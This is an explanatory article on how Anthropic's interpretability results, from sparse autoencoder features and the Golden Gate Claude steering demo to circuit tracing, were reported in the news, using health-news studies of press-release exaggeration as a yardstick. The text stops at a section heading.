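# How AI interpretability results became news: Golden Gate Claude, feature maps and circuit tracing

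## What was announced, and how does a technical result reach the news?

Golden Gate Claude was a version of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose answers kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, put it online for 24 hours, starting on 23 May 2024 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude*. The company wanted to show the public a result in interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

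Anthropic has since announced several more interpretability results, usually with a technical paper and a plain-language article on the same day. News outlets have turned them into stories about maps of an AI's mind, secret planning and mind reading. Words like "concept", "thought" and "plan" in this context refer to patterns in lists of numbers, so readers need to know roughly what the researchers measured to judge whether a story exaggerated.

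### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. A neuron is a single unit of the model, and its activation is one number.

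Researchers mostly can't read a model by taking one neuron at a time and looking for the texts that give it a high value. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated Anthropic brochure for business customers, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mean little until they combine. The comparison is loose, since letters make words by their order and activations combine by addition.

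A feature is a pattern of activations that tends to appear with a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space. The space has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model could represent a great many features with little interference. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind the bridge demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present both ideas (concepts as directions, and more directions than dimensions) as hypotheses. They also checked that their features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

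### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers find a model's features by training a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. The SAE learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Researchers also call this method dictionary learning.

The first half of the SAE is the encoder. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $D$ numbers, and computes a strength for each of $F$ possible features:

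$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of $D$ weights that the SAE learns for that feature, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength.

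The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one for each feature $i$, plus a learned offset $\mathbf{b}$ (a list of $D$ numbers).

Training adjusts all of these weights and offsets to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

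$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over the training activations, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds a penalty for every active feature, and the researchers set the size of that penalty with the number $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

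As a toy example of this trade-off, suppose an activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "fog" with (0, 1) and "code bug" with (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder's weights equal these directions, and set all offsets to zero. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder computes 3 for bridge, 1 for fog and −2.6 for code bug, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then adds 3 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1) to recover (3, 1) exactly. For the activation (−3, −4), bridge and fog are 0 after ReLU and code bug is 5, so the decoder computes 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) and again recovers the activation exactly. Two numbers can represent three concepts this way as long as bugs and bridges rarely appear together.

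All three directions have length 1, so describing (3, 1) with both bridge and fog gives a penalty of 4λ and no error. Leaving fog out gives a penalty of 3λ and an error of 1. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 2 with fog and 2.5 without it, so the SAE keeps fog. At λ = 2, they are 8 and 7, so the SAE does better without it. Which concepts end up in the dictionary therefore depends partly on λ, which the researchers choose.

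Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The loss doesn't refer to bridges, or to meaning at all. Someone labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and proposing a description. To test their labels, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well texts that activated a feature fitted its description, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the four simple features they tested this way, the fit was good where the feature was strongly active and looser where it was weak. They had more trouble testing how reliably a feature turns on when the concept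 is present.

### Feature steering and circuit tracing

A feature that appears whenever a text mentions the bridge might still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for an effect by feature steering, in which they set the feature to an artificially high or low value while the model runs and see how the output changes. In the toy case, setting bridge to 30 would send (30, 1) to the later layers in place of (3, 1). For the real bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues used ten times the highest value they had recorded. Anthropic stresses in its post *Golden Gate Claude* that this involves no hidden instruction to play a bridge and no further training on new data. Steering is good evidence that a feature can influence the output, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, where it never gets near such a value.

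An SAE identifies active features but doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing links features into a graph of the steps by which a model may have reached one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues first train a relative of the SAE to imitate one kind of component inside the model, then substitute it for that component to get a "replacement model" built from readable features. For a single prompt, they add corrections until the replacement's output matches the original's exactly, and they freeze the model's attention, the part that moves information between tokens. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, and these contributions are the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour explained. In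 one example, the model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG". The graph may not match the original model's steps, because two networks can give the same answer by different routes. The researchers therefore alter features in the original model and check that the effects agree with the graph, which they generally did, with some deviations.

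Two methods that Anthropic announced in 2026 produce words instead of graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds for each word in a model's vocabulary the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Reporters can quote this kind of output much more easily than a graph with hundreds of nodes.

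### From paper to headline

The company's own researchers write the first document, the technical paper. Anthropic publishes its papers on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where they don't have to pass a journal's peer review. Outsiders can't rerun most of the experiments, because Claude's weights are secret. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, for safety and competitive reasons.

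Anthropic has opened parts of the work to outside checks. In May 2025 it released its circuit-tracing tools so that other people could apply the method to models with public weights. Before publishing the J-lens paper in July 2026, it also invited commentary from neuroscientists, philosophers and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at the rival laboratory Google DeepMind. The reviewers gave the paper real scrutiny, though Anthropic chose them. In the collected commentary (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the paper changed partly in response to their queries. Nanda repeated some of the findings on an open model.

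The company post comes out alongside the paper and serves as a press release. For the 2024 paper, Anthropic published *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which explained features to general readers and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs on the team. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did the same for circuit tracing. These posts carry no byline, so readers can't tell which phrases came from the researchers and which from communications staff. University press releases are partly similar, since scientists approve the releases about their own studies, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. However, a journal has usually reviewed those studies first.

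Reporters can also find material without reading a paper. A demo lets people produce their own anecdotes. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, asked Golden Gate Claude to name a pet pelican and called the experience "absurdly fun and weird" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*). Videos and social media posts supply quotable sentences. Researchers also give briefings and interviews. The publisher Tim O'Reilly heard Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic give a short talk and then hosted him on his live show, which prompted O'Reilly's *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human* (2026). Private briefings, unlike that interview, usually leave no public record, so nobody can later compare a reporter's wording with what the researcher said.

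The news story is the first document written outside the company, and the reporter may work from any of the earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) came out on the day of the July announcement and drew on a company video, a post on X and the paper. Editors check a story like this against the documents and the people quoted, but they cannot test the measurement itself.

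In many newsrooms an editor, not the reporter, writes the headline, and a story can have more than one. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, covered the same announcement for the technology site Tom's Hardware. The headline carefully attributes the claim to the company and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks. On the page it ends with the words "revealing more of what makes LLMs tick" (LLMs are large language models), but the version for sharing on Twitter omits "more of", which makes a partial advance sound complete.

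Rewritten summaries come last, written by people or programs that have read the earlier texts but spoken to nobody. Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026) appeared about two weeks after the announcement, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, in the byline. The page has a "Verified pipeline" label and a count of four sources, but neither is an outside check on the research.

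### What counts as exaggeration

A claim can become stronger at any of these steps, and research on health news measures the change using the scientific paper as a baseline. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, counted a press release or news story as exaggerated when it went beyond the matching statement in the paper. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "might increase cancer risk" ranks higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, used the same baseline when they repeated the study.

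In interpretability, too, an exaggeration is a claim in a post or news story that is stronger than the matching claim in the technical paper. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A journalist who took a "deception" feature as proof that Claude lies to its users would be mistaking knowledge of lies for actual lying. Dropping a caveat, a stated limit on what a result shows, is a separate fault, and a story can do it even while repeating every claim in the paper's exact words.

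The definition doesn't account for exaggeration in the paper itself. Sumner and colleagues say that many published papers already contain exaggeration, and so that their counts are probably too low. The problem is likely to be worse for a company's papers, which need not have passed a journal's review. It also affects vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues write of "the model's understanding of bugs in code", so a headline announcing that Claude understands bugs would score as faithful, even if a critic thinks "understands" is too strong in both places.

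### The announcements in order

The public announcements covered here run from October 2023, when Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, to the J-lens paper of July 2026. Since then the team has published technical notes and a change of plan, but these were not results presented to the public. In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved J-lens in *Circuits Updates*, a series that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. On 3 December Lindsey (2026) set out a shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

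| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dictionary learning on a one-layer language model | Technical paper |
| 21 May 2024 | Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Paper and company post |
| 23 May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | 24-hour public demo and company post |
| 27 March 2025 | Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two papers and a company post |
| 29 May 2025 | Circuit-tracing tools for open models | Code and interactive demo |
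| October 2025 | Introspection in language models | Technical paper |
| 7 May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Paper, company post, code and demo |
| 6 July 2026 | The J-lens | Paper, company post, video, code, demo and invited commentary |

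## When a press release exaggerates, does the news follow?

Health news usually repeats a press release's exaggerations, at least for causal claims. To find this out, researchers have to compare the scientific paper, the press release and the news story. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News*, looked at 130 health stories and found that 88% contained spin, meaning misleading reporting or interpretation of a study's results. They did not determine whether journalists had added the spin or taken it from the scientific articles.

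### The 2014 study of UK universities

In 2014, Sumner and colleagues compared research papers with their press releases and with news stories about the same research. They collected all 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities had issued in 2011, and found the peer-reviewed paper behind each one. They then searched the national press, the BBC and Reuters and found 668 stories about the research. Coding one release with its paper and stories took three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

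The coders looked for exaggerated advice, causal claims and relevance to humans. They rated advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice addressed to the public. If a paper only hinted that children stay fitter when they exercise with a friend, but the release told parents to arrange this, the coders counted it as exaggeration.

For causal claims, they used studies that had only observed a correlation. If people who drink more wine are also more stressed, the wine may cause the stress, the stress may lead to drinking, or something else may cause both. The coders compared the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion with the title and first two sentences of the release and of each story, where writers usually put their main claim.

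For research on animals, cells or simulations, they checked whether the release or story presented the findings as being about people when the paper did not. For example, a sentence about how "a pregnant mother's stress level" affects her baby would count if the study was done on mice.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of stories with it, after an exaggerated release | Share of stories with it, after any other release | Odds ratio |
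|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios in the last column are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After a release with an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of stories exaggerated and 19% did not, so the odds were 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. After other releases they were 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

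$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.18/0.82} \approx 19.4$$

The published odds ratio is 19.7, which the abstract rounds to 20. Calculating it from the rounded percentages gives a slightly different value. A story was 81/18, or 4.5, times as likely to exaggerate when the press release did. *Why hype in press releases is ineffective and how to fix it* (2022), an article from the European Parliament's European Science-Media Hub, overstates the 2014 result by describing the news as "20 times more likely to be hyped".

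The odds ratios are also imprecise, especially for animal research, where only 48 releases led to any news. The 95% confidence intervals are 15 to 211 for animal research, 7.6 to 51 for causal claims, and 3.5 to 12 for advice. Even the lower bounds are well above 1, the value for no association.

Newsrooms also added exaggeration of their own. In the causal analysis, 92 stories followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed one that wasn't exaggerated. Applying the percentages gives roughly 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second. So about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and in the other three the exaggeration came from journalists or their other sources.

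### Did the result hold up?

Sumner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2016 with 534 press releases from eight leading journals, including the *Lancet*, *Nature* and the *BMJ*, and 582 news stories. The journals exaggerated less than the universities had, with 23% of releases overstating advice and 21% overstating causal claims. Authors tend to have less say in a journal's release than in their university's, so this result counts against the common belief that scientists rein in their press officers. The news again tended to match the release. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of stories did too, compared with 26% when it didn't, an odds ratio of 10.9. The gap was smaller for advice, at 46% and 25%, an odds ratio of 2.4. Stories were also several times as likely to include a caveat when the release did.

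An independent Dutch team found an even stronger link. In *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018) coded 129 Dutch press releases from 2015 and 185 news stories. In one example, a paper reported that people in creative jobs had Parkinson's disease less often, but the release and the news both claimed that creative work protects against it. Of 37 stories that followed an exaggerated release, 34 exaggerated, compared with 6 of 105 that followed other releases. The team reports this as a relative risk of 16 (92% divided by 5.7%). The same counts give an odds ratio of 187, so the Dutch and British figures are comparable only if both use the same measure.

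In 2019, Bratton and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Sumner's, studied 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every document. The result for causal claims was almost unchanged, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it did not. The result for animal research also held, with figures of 72% and 9%.

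The link for advice disappeared. Stories exaggerated advice 49% of the time after an exaggerated release and 60% after other releases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that readers shouldn't eat too much of it. Under their definition, that counts as exaggerated advice because the paper didn't include it. I wouldn't read much into the advice figures in any of these studies, including the 2014 one.

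The rate of animal-to-human exaggeration in press releases fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the later sample. Researchers and press officers had told the team that they left out the animals partly to avoid identifying laboratories that used them. Most of the universities then signed an agreement to be open about animal research, which probably explains much of the fall. At least some of what the coders counted as exaggeration therefore reflected caution about protesters more than hype.

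Causal claims give the most consistent results across the four samples:

| Sample | Releases with exaggerated causal claims | Exaggerated stories, after exaggerated v other releases | Releases that got any coverage, exaggerated v other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% v 18% | 57% v 50% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% v 26% | 66% v 49% |
| Dutch universities, 2015 | 20% | 92% v 6% | 71% v 49% |
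| UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% v 16% | 57% v 56% |

### Did exaggeration bring more coverage?

In the 2014 study, exaggeration gave press officers no clear advantage in getting into the news. Releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one story 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, and the gap was also 7 percentage points for advice and for animal research. None of these gaps was statistically significant. Among releases that made the news, the exaggerated ones didn't get significantly more stories each.

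Later studies disagree on whether exaggerated releases get more coverage. Schat and colleagues found that they were 1.45 times as likely to be covered, though the sample had only 21 such releases and the confidence interval's lower bound was 1.02. In the journal sample, releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage (34% against 53%). Bratton and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage for any kind of exaggeration and concluded in 2019 that there "appears to be no benefit".

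That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. For causal claims, exaggerated releases made the news more often in all four samples, by between 1 and 22 percentage points, and the confidence interval in Bratton and colleagues' sample extends to an advantage of about 21 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. But exaggeration isn't necessary for coverage, since about half of the releases without it made the news.

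Sumner and colleagues also caution that press officers may exaggerate more when a paper is dull. If so, equal coverage would mean that exaggeration had helped the dull papers catch up.

### Exaggeration that starts in the paper

All of these studies take the paper's wording as the baseline. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) instead judged the wording against the trial results. It examined 70 randomised trials with press releases for spin, defined as reporting that emphasises, intentionally or not, the benefit of the experimental treatment. A typical case is an abstract that highlights one subgroup of patients when the trial's main outcome showed no significant effect.

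They found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the releases. They also found news stories for 41 of the trials. Seventeen of those trials had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of them the same spin appeared in both the release and the news. Only 3 of the other 24 had a release that introduced spin. The two reviewers agreed only moderately well on what counted as spin, but the pattern suggests that press officers mostly passed on what the researchers had written.

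The two studies measure exaggeration differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a third of university releases went beyond their papers. Sumner's method counts a release that repeats an abstract's exaggeration as faithful, while Yavchitz's counts it as spin. Yavchitz's sample also consisted of randomised trials, which can support causal claims, so the most common exaggeration in Sumner's sample, presenting a correlation as a cause, rarely arises there.

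Exaggeration is also common in papers that don't report trials. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of 168 papers based on correlations already made causal claims. They excluded those papers from their analysis of press releases because they were not studying claims that came straight from the paper.

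The exaggeration rate also depends on how finely the coders divide the scale. In the original scheme, moving from "linked to" to "might cause" counts as exaggeration. Members of the team later merged such wordings because readers didn't reliably tell them apart, and the share of university releases with exaggerated causal claims dropped from 33% to 19%. Exaggeration in releases was still associated with exaggeration in the news after the change.

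### Studies that go beyond health

Researchers have studied computer science less, and most of that work uses software to code the texts. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to recognise when sentences from a paper and a news story report the same finding, and to score how much the information had changed. They applied it to medicine, biology, psychology and computer science, and obtained 1.1 million matched pairs from 26,784 stories. Press releases and specialist science outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news did.

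That gives newsrooms a larger role than the health studies might suggest, although the score counts any change of information, including a fair simplification. Wright and colleagues used separate models for strength and certainty, and found that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts and overstate findings from limitations sections. The first finding is hard to reconcile with Sumner's results. Part of the reason may be that Sumner's coders looked only at headlines and opening sentences, where journalists have the most reason to be bold, while Wright and colleagues matched sentences from anywhere in a story.

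*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) is another comparison of papers with science news and tweets. The news and tweets presented 15% of the papers' certain findings as uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones as certain. Changes in generality were more one-sided, with most of the reported findings broader than the originals. Someone who checks only for added certainty could therefore miss the more common distortion.

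For AI, the best evidence concerns human-like language. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) hid the name of a system in a sentence and used a language model to predict which pronoun would fill the gap. If "he" or "she" was more probable than "it", they counted the sentence as treating the system as a person. They scored the abstracts of about 600,000 papers, mostly in computer science, and 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited such papers. The news scored higher than the abstracts, even when they compared it only with the papers it cited. But they didn't score press releases, so the study can't show whether journalists added the human terms or found them in an announcement.

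Language that makes AI sound human can also start in the research papers. Cheng and colleagues found that such language had increased in papers over 15 years and was especially common in those about language models. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reports that the rise has continued.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US newspapers covered AI in a mostly cautious tone. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, so it is worth noting whom a story quotes. Tone does not measure accuracy, however, because a gloomy story can also exaggerate what a system does.

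### Why the link may not be cause and effect

In the health studies, news stories were more often exaggerated when the press releases were. The same pattern could appear even if journalists never read a press release, so it doesn't establish that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

Exaggerated press releases can go with exaggerated news stories even when the releases have no influence on journalists. Suppose there are 1,000 papers, each with one release and one story, and that press officers and journalists work separately. Half of the papers are worded so temptingly that anyone who summarises them exaggerates nine times in ten. For the other half, people exaggerate one time in ten. Press officers will then exaggerate 450 of the tempting papers and 50 of the others, making 500 exaggerated releases. Of the stories about those 500 papers, 405 + 5 = 410 will be exaggerated, or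 82%. Of the stories about the other 500 papers, 45 + 45 = 90 will be exaggerated, or 18%. These are almost exactly the figures for causal claims in 2014.

Real papers probably don't divide so sharply, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the association could arise because a scientist gave the same overstated account to the press officer and to a reporter, a journal issued its own release, or a journalist copied another news story. The coding could also create some of it, because coders compare both the release and the story with the same paper. If a coder underrates the strength of the paper's claim, both will look exaggerated.

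Releases probably do have some influence, though. Schat and colleagues noticed while coding that stories often copied the release word for word. Quotations and study details in the 2014 sample also suggested that releases were the main source of the news. A randomised trial of reworded releases has since tested the link more directly.

A change in how releases were written offers a weaker test. Bratton and colleagues compared releases from the six months after the 2014 study came out with releases from the same months a year earlier. Causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13% in releases and from 30% to 20% in the news, though the fall in the news was not statistically significant. They argue that this is about what we should expect if releases influence the news. If 70% of stories overstate after an overstated release and 15% after any other, the expected rate in the news is 0.70 × 28% +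 0.15 × 72%, or about 30%, before the change, and 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87%, or about 22%, after it. At those rates, halving overstatement in releases would reduce it in the news by only about a quarter.

It is doubtful that the 2014 study caused the fall. Press offices change staff, and 2014 may have been a bad year. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used trained classifiers on 16,431 pairs of papers and releases from 2008 to 2020 and found a slow decline from 2010, with no sudden drop. The releases came from an international distribution service, so the analysis could have missed a change confined to a few British universities. Yu, Wang and colleagues also confirmed that universities exaggerate more than journals (25.3% versus 16.7%).

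### Four comparisons for interpretability

Interpretability papers rarely give health advice or report experiments on mice, so the original categories need replacing. Four comparisons cover the ways a claim about a model's internal computations is most likely to be exaggerated. The example wordings in the table are invented.

| Comparison | What to check against the paper | Weaker wording | Stronger wording |
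|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much of the model did the researchers examine? | "features in one layer of one model" | "how AI works" |
| Mental states | Does a representation of X become thinking or wanting X? | "a feature active on text about deception" | "the AI wants to deceive" |
| Safety benefit | Does "could help" become "helps"? | "could help find unsafe behaviour" | "helps find unsafe behaviour" |
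| Novelty | Does an extension of earlier work become a first? | "applies a known method to a larger model" | "the first look inside an AI" |

Reporting an interpretability result as if it applied beyond the model or layer studied is like reporting an animal result as if it applied to humans. The Claude 3 Sonnet features, for example, came from the middle layer of a single model, so a story about how language models in general represent ideas widens the claim. The wider claim may turn out to be true, but the story exaggerates unless the paper made that claim first.

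Claims of safety benefit are closest to the causal scale in Sumner's scheme. A method that could help engineers find dangerous behaviour may never do so in practice, just as a food that might reduce a risk may turn out not to. Novelty has no equivalent in the scheme, but it matters here because the announcements build on each other. The 2024 paper took a method that Anthropic had already tried on a one-layer model in October 2023 and applied it to a large model.

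The procedure can otherwise stay the same. The coder finds the strongest matching statement in the paper and compares it with the headline and opening sentences of the company post, then with those of the news story. This gives the company and the journalist the benefit of the doubt. The coder records headlines separately from the story, and missing caveats separately from stronger claims. There are too few announcements to calculate meaningful percentages or odds ratios, but the method can still show at which step a particular claim became stronger.

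Mental states are the hardest of the four to code, partly because the papers use words such as "understanding". Software is also a poor substitute for reading each sentence. Cheng and colleagues' examples of highly human-like language include a news sentence stating that language models "don't actually think".

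## What did Golden Gate Claude show?

Golden Gate Claude showed that changing a single feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet could change what the model wrote. It was much weaker evidence that this technique, called steering, is precise or useful. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, later tested steering and found side effects that a feature's label didn't predict. In these tests, an ordinary written instruction usually worked at least as well.

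### Evidence that the feature responds to the bridge

The feature's label, 34M/31164353, means feature number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of its strongest activations came from references to the bridge. Weaker ones came from similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers also checked whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded only to the English name. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language they reported, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other.

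The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Some features respond to almost any image, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those left. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so this is a demonstration and doesn't give a success rate.

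Together, these checks are good evidence that the feature tracks the bridge itself rather than a string of English letters. The model also uses other features to represent the bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next most active features included one for the word "bridge" in many languages and another for the names of landmarks.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature was also unusually easy to interpret. Templeton and colleagues introduced their results with it and three others, for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these four because their clear meanings made automated scoring more reliable, and they state that the four are not meant to represent the rest of the features.

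### Holding the feature at ten times its maximum

To steer the model, the researchers split each activation $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over. In the reconstruction they replaced the strength of one feature, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, with a fixed value $c$. They then added the error back unchanged. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the new activation is

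$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. In the earlier toy example, setting the bridge strength to 30 means adding 27 × (1, 0) to the activation (3, 1). The researchers did this at every token, including the tokens of the user's own question.

When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it was software and had none. With the bridge feature held at ten times its recorded maximum, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

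This is a proper experiment because only the feature changed, while the model and the question stayed the same. The researchers had interpreted the feature from texts that activate it, then switched it on in a conversation where it would normally be off. The effect could have been unrelated to bridges, so its match with their interpretation is evidence for that interpretation.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. When they set a feature to around 100 times its normal maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever.

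### The public demonstration

Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let anyone chat with a steered model by clicking a bridge logo on its website. Anthropic wrote in its post that if you asked the model how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If you asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

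The post also warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring" ways, and a notice in the chat told users not to expect reasonable responses. The warnings were justified. When Willison asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, the model listed Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater among the ingredients, included a step that required a hot air balloon or helicopter, and used the non-word "divtain". *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reproduces a screenshot in which a user asks for pancake instructions without mentioning bridges, and the model begins by recommending the views from the Golden Gate Bridge. The blogger, who missed the demo, says they can't substantiate the examples that people posted.

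Press interest had started with the paper. VentureBeat covered the bridge experiment on the day of publication and called this kind of manipulation "a little like AI mind control". The comparison is dramatic, but VentureBeat reported the strength of the steering correctly and quoted the normal answer beside the steered one. It also said the research was early and limited in scope. Its subheading about getting Claude "to think it's a bridge" is only slightly stronger than the paper's wording, that the model "starts to self-identify as the Golden Gate Bridge".

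The New York Times podcast Hard Fork made a bigger claim than Anthropic had. The description of its episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) said Josh Batson of Anthropic would explain how the bridge experiment "represents a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work". In its own post, Anthropic had said only that it was more confident that "we're beginning to understand" them. Like a headline, an episode description isn't a fair sample of the interview, but many people will have read only the description.

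The demo had merits as public education. Few people can interpret a plot of feature activations, but anyone could ask for a recipe and see the bridge turn up in it. The subject was harmless, and because users chose the questions, they saw the failures as well as the successes. They also learned that engineers can change a chatbot's behaviour by adjusting its internal workings, without giving it new instructions.

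The idea also spread beyond Anthropic. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to make an open model from Meta constantly mention the Eiffel Tower, as Golden Gate Claude had done with the bridge. The blog AI Weirdness then used his model to explain to general readers why steering is hard to control, noting that the model also brought up elevators, views, climbing and towers in general, and sometimes produced garbled text.

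Users could not check what made Claude keep mentioning the bridge. A hidden instruction to do so would have led to similar conversations, so they had to take Anthropic's word that there wasn't one. The chats added little to the scientific evidence in the paper.

### Was it "a precise, surgical change"?

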